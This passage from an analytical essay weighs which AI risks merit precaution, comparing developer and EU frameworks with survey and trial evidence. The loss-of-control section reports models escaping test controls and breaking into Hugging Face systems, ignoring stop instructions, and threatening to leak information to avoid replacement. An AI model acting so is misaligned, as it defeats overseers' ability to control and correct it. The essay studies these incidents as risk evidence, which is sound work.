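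Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies will determine the pace of development, and the world may be less safe. It also found that some of the protections it had promised for very capable models might be impossible for a single company to achieve. Critics reply that the commitment to pause was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became difficult. They say such a promise offers little reassurance if the company withdraws it as the danger approaches.

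### When a competitor goes first

Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said that the company may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not add meaningfully to the overall risk. OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is generally scathing about the company but approves of the clause, because it considers openly weakening safeguards better than doing so quietly.

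If every developer followed this rule, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards, so the rule would never take effect. It applies only because some developers don't follow it, and the least careful of them sets the minimum for the others. Small additions to the risk can also accumulate. Suppose a reckless company's model creates a 2% yearly chance of disaster, and five other companies each relax their safeguards because doing so adds only half a percentage point. Together, the five raise the yearly chance to 4.5%, more than double the original risk.

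The clause is also hard to reconcile with the net new criterion. OpenAI decides which risks to track by comparing its models with a world that has no frontier AI, but it may set its safeguards by comparing those models with a world where a competitor has already released a dangerous one. Under the second comparison, each company has to do less about its own models as the number of dangerous models grows.

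Competition is a better excuse for weak safeguards against some risks than against others. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's model, stricter safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic may save few lives. This reasoning does not apply when a company loses control of its own model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no other company's conduct had made the intrusion more likely, and OpenAI could have prevented it alone. The argument for matching competitors therefore supports weaker safeguards against misuse at most, but the commitment that Anthropic gave up also covered its own training.

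## Which AI risks meet the criteria

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's code of practice all treat biological weapons and large cyberattacks as extreme risks. They differ on manipulation, and none lists concentration of power. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these choices much better than others.

### A severity test that nearly every risk passes

The broadest recent comparison of AI risks suggests that severity alone can't decide which ones deserve precaution. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk,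 they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

If companies and governments add no new safeguards, the panel expects 18 of the 24 risks to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective safeguards, five risks stay above 10%, and none falls below 5%.

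| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Many risks meet the criteria partly because the financial threshold for a catastrophe is low. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The US government values a life at $14.2 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to $14.2 trillion, about 140 times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore place fraud in the top level far more easily than a pandemic.

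The panel's figures are probably too high as well. Some of the experts had volunteered, and for some risks only 34 gave ratings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. If the 24 catastrophes were independent, the panel's figures would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more by 2030. The study did not estimate this combined chance, and many of the catastrophes would overlap. Even if they overlapped completely, the chance would still be at least 21.5%, the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

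A test that 18 of 24 risks pass can screen out minor harms, but it does little to narrow the list. Ranking the risks doesn't help either, because the average severity scores of the top five range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Asking which risks stay high after cost-effective safeguards is more informative. Those five include environmental harm and unemployment, however, which few people would manage by requiring proof of safety before releasing a model. Whether people could undo each harm and whether it would be new are questions that separate the risks better, but the survey did not cover them.

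### Biological weapons

An engineered epidemic could be as severe as any AI risk short of human extinction. Nobody can undo its spread, although vaccines can limit it. The mechanism is established, since several governments built biological weapons in the twentieth century. The disputed criterion is whether AI adds to the risk that already exists.

AI clearly helps with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. METR, which tests AI systems, notes that one model from early 2025 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

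Results from the laboratory are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

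So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though they could not rule out that it had no effect. At 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the AI group got through.

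Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and found that the models were partly responsible for the lack of uplift. In one task, participants first chose materials and a method, which they could do on a computer. The original study recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded in the laboratory. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate to as much as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

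This matters because sceptics have counted on a lack of "tacit knowledge", the skill people acquire only through practice, to stop amateurs from succeeding. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is more concerned that such evaluations are far from estimating real-world risk. The central question is how novices would do in the same laboratory with today's models, which a trial of 2025 models cannot show.

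Developers' own trials also leave the question open. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked people with limited scientific training to plan attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. They confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, which OpenAI leaves on its second list. That choice can be defended on severity, because a radiological device would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic, but it means OpenAI doesn't track the weapon for which this study found the clearest effect.

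The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam, a new model, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a rival's model, in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a small trial without a statistically significant result cannot establish that. Comparing a model with a rival's also has the same rising-baseline problem as Meta's original net new test.

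Experts may be a greater concern than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The scientists had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but Anthropic was unsure of their aims (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). AI agents also let experts test far more designs than before, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

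In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) say they know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. But scientists have used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses worked. Chan and colleagues also cite a survey in which 61.5% of the potentially dangerous biological AI tools were fully open source, so nobody can withdraw them.

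The uncertainty is bounded, since specialists have estimated how much AI would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic. The evidence that AI gives help beyond what other sources offer is strong for tasks done on a computer and suggestive for laboratory work, and it is likely to grow as models improve. Given how bad an epidemic could be, that is enough to justify safeguards before release.

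### Large cyberattacks

Cyberattacks using AI are plausible because they already happen. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, succeeded in a few cases. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the same method had spread to criminals, activists and lone operators.

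One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, had AI agents check whether security software could detect its malicious programs and rewrite any that were detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work for a criminal who stole more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours.

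These are old crimes, but a single operator can now run a campaign that recently required a skilled team. This meets the net new test on both cost and type of attacker. Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. The cases also involved Anthropic's less capable models.

Results on capability tests have changed quickly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, states that models can carry out multi-step attacks on undefended practice networks. It cites OpenAI's July results as evidence that they cannot yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. By September, OpenAI's Astra model had crossed the company's Critical threshold.

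The dispute is about severity. Anthropic's cases mainly involve theft and extortion. In 2017, the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. It would take twenty such attacks to reach $200 billion, the bottom of OpenAI's range for severe harm. An attack on hospitals or power grids could also kill people, but it is unclear whether thousands could die before engineers restored service.

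Pessimists reply that AI could run many attacks at once, so past losses may be a poor guide to future ones. Optimists point out that defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends partly on whether attackers or defenders get the best models first. The damage is only partly reversible, because owners can restore erased data from backups but can't make stolen secrets secret again. Precaution is therefore reasonable for the few models that can attack well-defended systems unaided, while fraud and data theft are mostly a matter for ordinary risk management.

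### Loss of human control

Loss of control is net new by definition, because it cannot happen without an AI system. A lasting loss of control could also be the most severe and irreversible of these risks. The dispute is over how plausible it is, and the testing incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that, during cybersecurity tests in July, several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared systems, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

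Anthropic's incidents were different because a configuration mistake had connected its models to the internet. In a September assessment, the company found that the models had too readily dismissed evidence that their targets were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

The OpenAI incident shows that a model pursuing an assigned task can get past real barriers against its developer's wishes. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that this happened only in fiction or in staged experiments. The incident is weaker evidence about what models do in normal use, since OpenAI had set these models hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards. Anthropic's incidents are better evidence of recklessness and human error than of models escaping.

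The incidents do not show how severe a loss of control could be. People could still stop the models and investigate, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. A catastrophe would require several further steps. Suppose a model must escape, then survive outside its developer's systems, then gain enough power to resist everyone trying to stop it. If each step had a 10% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. Raising the first probability to 90% because of the incidents would raise the total to 0.9%. That is a large increase, but the total still depends on the other two steps, about which the incidents reveal little.

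Staged tests offer some evidence on the later steps. The World Internet Conference cites experiments in which some models ignored instructions to stop. In other experiments, set in fictional companies, models threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced. These tests show that models can resist people, but not that they would succeed if people were prepared.

The gap between superforecasters' and AI risk experts' estimates suggests that the uncertainty here is deep. Saeri and colleagues also found sharp disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, for which there is no historical record. Developers can still target precautions at the step that has already gone wrong, by isolating test systems and monitoring models before release.

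### Mass manipulation

The official and company schemes differ more on manipulation than on any other risk. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, while the EU's code included manipulation and Google DeepMind added it to its framework. That September, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's threshold, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

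The schemes differ little on plausibility. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the more persuasive versions also made more false claims. Persuasion can therefore be measured, at least over one conversation. It is much harder to predict what happens when millions of people talk to such a model for months while also hearing opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and other chatbots.

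Whether a risk counts as severe depends largely on the units used to measure harm. Suppose a chatbot persuades 1% of the 20 million voters in an election to switch from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates changes by 400,000 votes, or two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race. Nobody has died, and no one could put a credible price on the result, so the harm may not meet OpenAI's definition, though it clearly meets the EU's broader one.

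OpenAI also requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and much manipulation is neither. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after complaints, and she won. A false belief that spreads gradually is harder to correct, but people sometimes change their minds. A stolen election is a stronger example of irremediable harm, since courts seldom order a new vote and a government can do lasting damage in one term.

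Whether persuasion meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion is also debatable. Propaganda is ancient, and states already employ people to spread it. AI makes propaganda cheaper and allows a different conversation with every voter, which might be enough. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which of the five criteria persuasion fails.

| Scheme | Treatment of manipulation | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
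| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Left out since 2025 | A risk must meet all five criteria, and severity means deaths, grave injuries or economic damage |
| EU code | Every signatory must assess it | Harm to rights and society counts, and a harm need not be sudden or permanent |
| Google DeepMind | Has a capability threshold | The harm must be severe, but the company has no checklist that requires it to be sudden |
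| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Covered, but the approach is "exploratory" | The law requires it, whatever the company's own criteria |

A second disagreement is about the remedy. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing models beforehand. In 2025 it said it would rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. These measures are sensible because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and coordinated messages, which a company can look for once a model is in use but can't see in a laboratory test.

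This is an argument for ordinary risk management, because the company would act after harmful use had begun. That approach works only while people use the model on the company's own servers. A reasonable compromise would be to rely on monitoring for hosted models and require persuasion tests before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model.

OpenAI's criteria lead fairly naturally to excluding manipulation, while the EU's lead to including it. The main question is whether a harm to democracy can be severe enough for precaution when no one can count it in deaths or dollars. If a scheme's severity threshold covers only harms that can be counted this way, the scheme should at least make that explicit, because the threshold excludes a type of harm no matter how large it becomes.

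### Concentration of power

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed worry more about the concentration of power than the official lists would suggest. They gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and 23.5% of them named it among their three greatest concerns. These figures are opinions, and the survey's definition combined rule by a few with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expected only greater inequality might still have given a high estimate.

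More direct evidence is limited. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that a few companies dominate the supply of the chips, cloud services and models behind generative AI, according to the World Internet Conference. Anthropic's misuse report describes surveillance systems that people built with Claude to identify and monitor dissidents. Governments spied on critics and companies formed monopolies long before AI, so neither finding shows that a catastrophe is developing.

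Irreversibility is disputed. Past dictatorships and monopolies have usually ended, partly because rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that AI could weaken this check by replacing human labour. A ruler whose police and civil service were AI systems would have much less to fear from strikes or mutinies. If that argument is right, a bad regime could last far longer than any before it, and the danger is also net new.

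The argument that AI could concentrate power rests on two assumptions: AI will replace most of the people on whom power depends, and one group will control that AI. Rival companies and governments may prevent any one group from gaining control. Nobody has a test for either assumption, so the uncertainty is deep. The risk is mainly accumulative, so early measurement is more useful than a halt.

Companies leave concentration of power off their lists because no safeguard inside a model can prevent its owner from becoming too powerful, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens. Developers are also poorly placed to judge this risk because they might gain that power themselves. Competition law, independent courts and limits on government surveillance are better remedies, and they are useful even if the worst fears are wrong.

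### Biased hiring software

Software that ranks job applicants can discriminate, and this harm is very plausible. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed people over 40 to pursue a joint age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Workday denies the claim.

Uncertainty is low because outsiders can measure the problem. If a hiring program puts forward 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the women's success rate is two-thirds of the men's. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of possible discrimination. An employer can run this check every month, then correct the software or stop using it. A rejected applicant may lose a job for good, but courts can award compensation, and the mistake does not prevent anyone from fixing the system. Discrimination in hiring is also not new, since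 human recruiters discriminated before employers used such software.

Severity is the only criterion in serious dispute, because one program can affect a huge number of people. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. But the harm consists of many separate decisions, and regulators can detect a pattern long before it threatens a whole society. The World Internet Conference recommends routine management, with human review and user feedback, for risks that are local, less urgent and easy to correct. It would reassess them if use expanded substantially or similar incidents accumulated.

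Ordinary risk management can be strict. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk because it affects people's rights, and imposes duties that apply before the software is sold. But the panel gave all 24 of its risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Applying precaution to every risk at or above that figure would mean treating a flawed hiring program the same way as a model that could help start an epidemic.

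### Verdicts on the six risks

The last column gives the treatment that the evidence best supports, assuming that precaution can take milder forms than a ban.

| Risk | Severe | Irreversible | Deeply uncertain | Plausible | Net new | Main dispute | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, once an infection spreads | Partly | Yes | Probably | Net new | Precaution: safeguards before release |
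| Large cyberattacks | Billions of dollars, but hundreds of billions unproven | Partly | Partly | Yes, and already happening | Yes, in cost and kind of attacker | Severity | Precaution for the most capable models, ordinary management for the rest |
| Loss of human control | Yes, if it lasts | Yes, if it lasts | Yes | First step shown, later steps disputed | Yes | Plausibility | Precaution: safeguards during testing and development |
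| Mass manipulation | Yes, if harm to democracy counts | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | In cost and reach | Severity | Monitoring, with tests before publishing weights |
| Concentration of power | Yes, if it lasts | Unclear | Yes | Yes, with disputed steps | Perhaps | Irreversibility | Early measurement and stronger legal checks |
| Biased hiring software | Rarely | Seldom | No | Yes, and measurable | No | Severity | Ordinary risk management |
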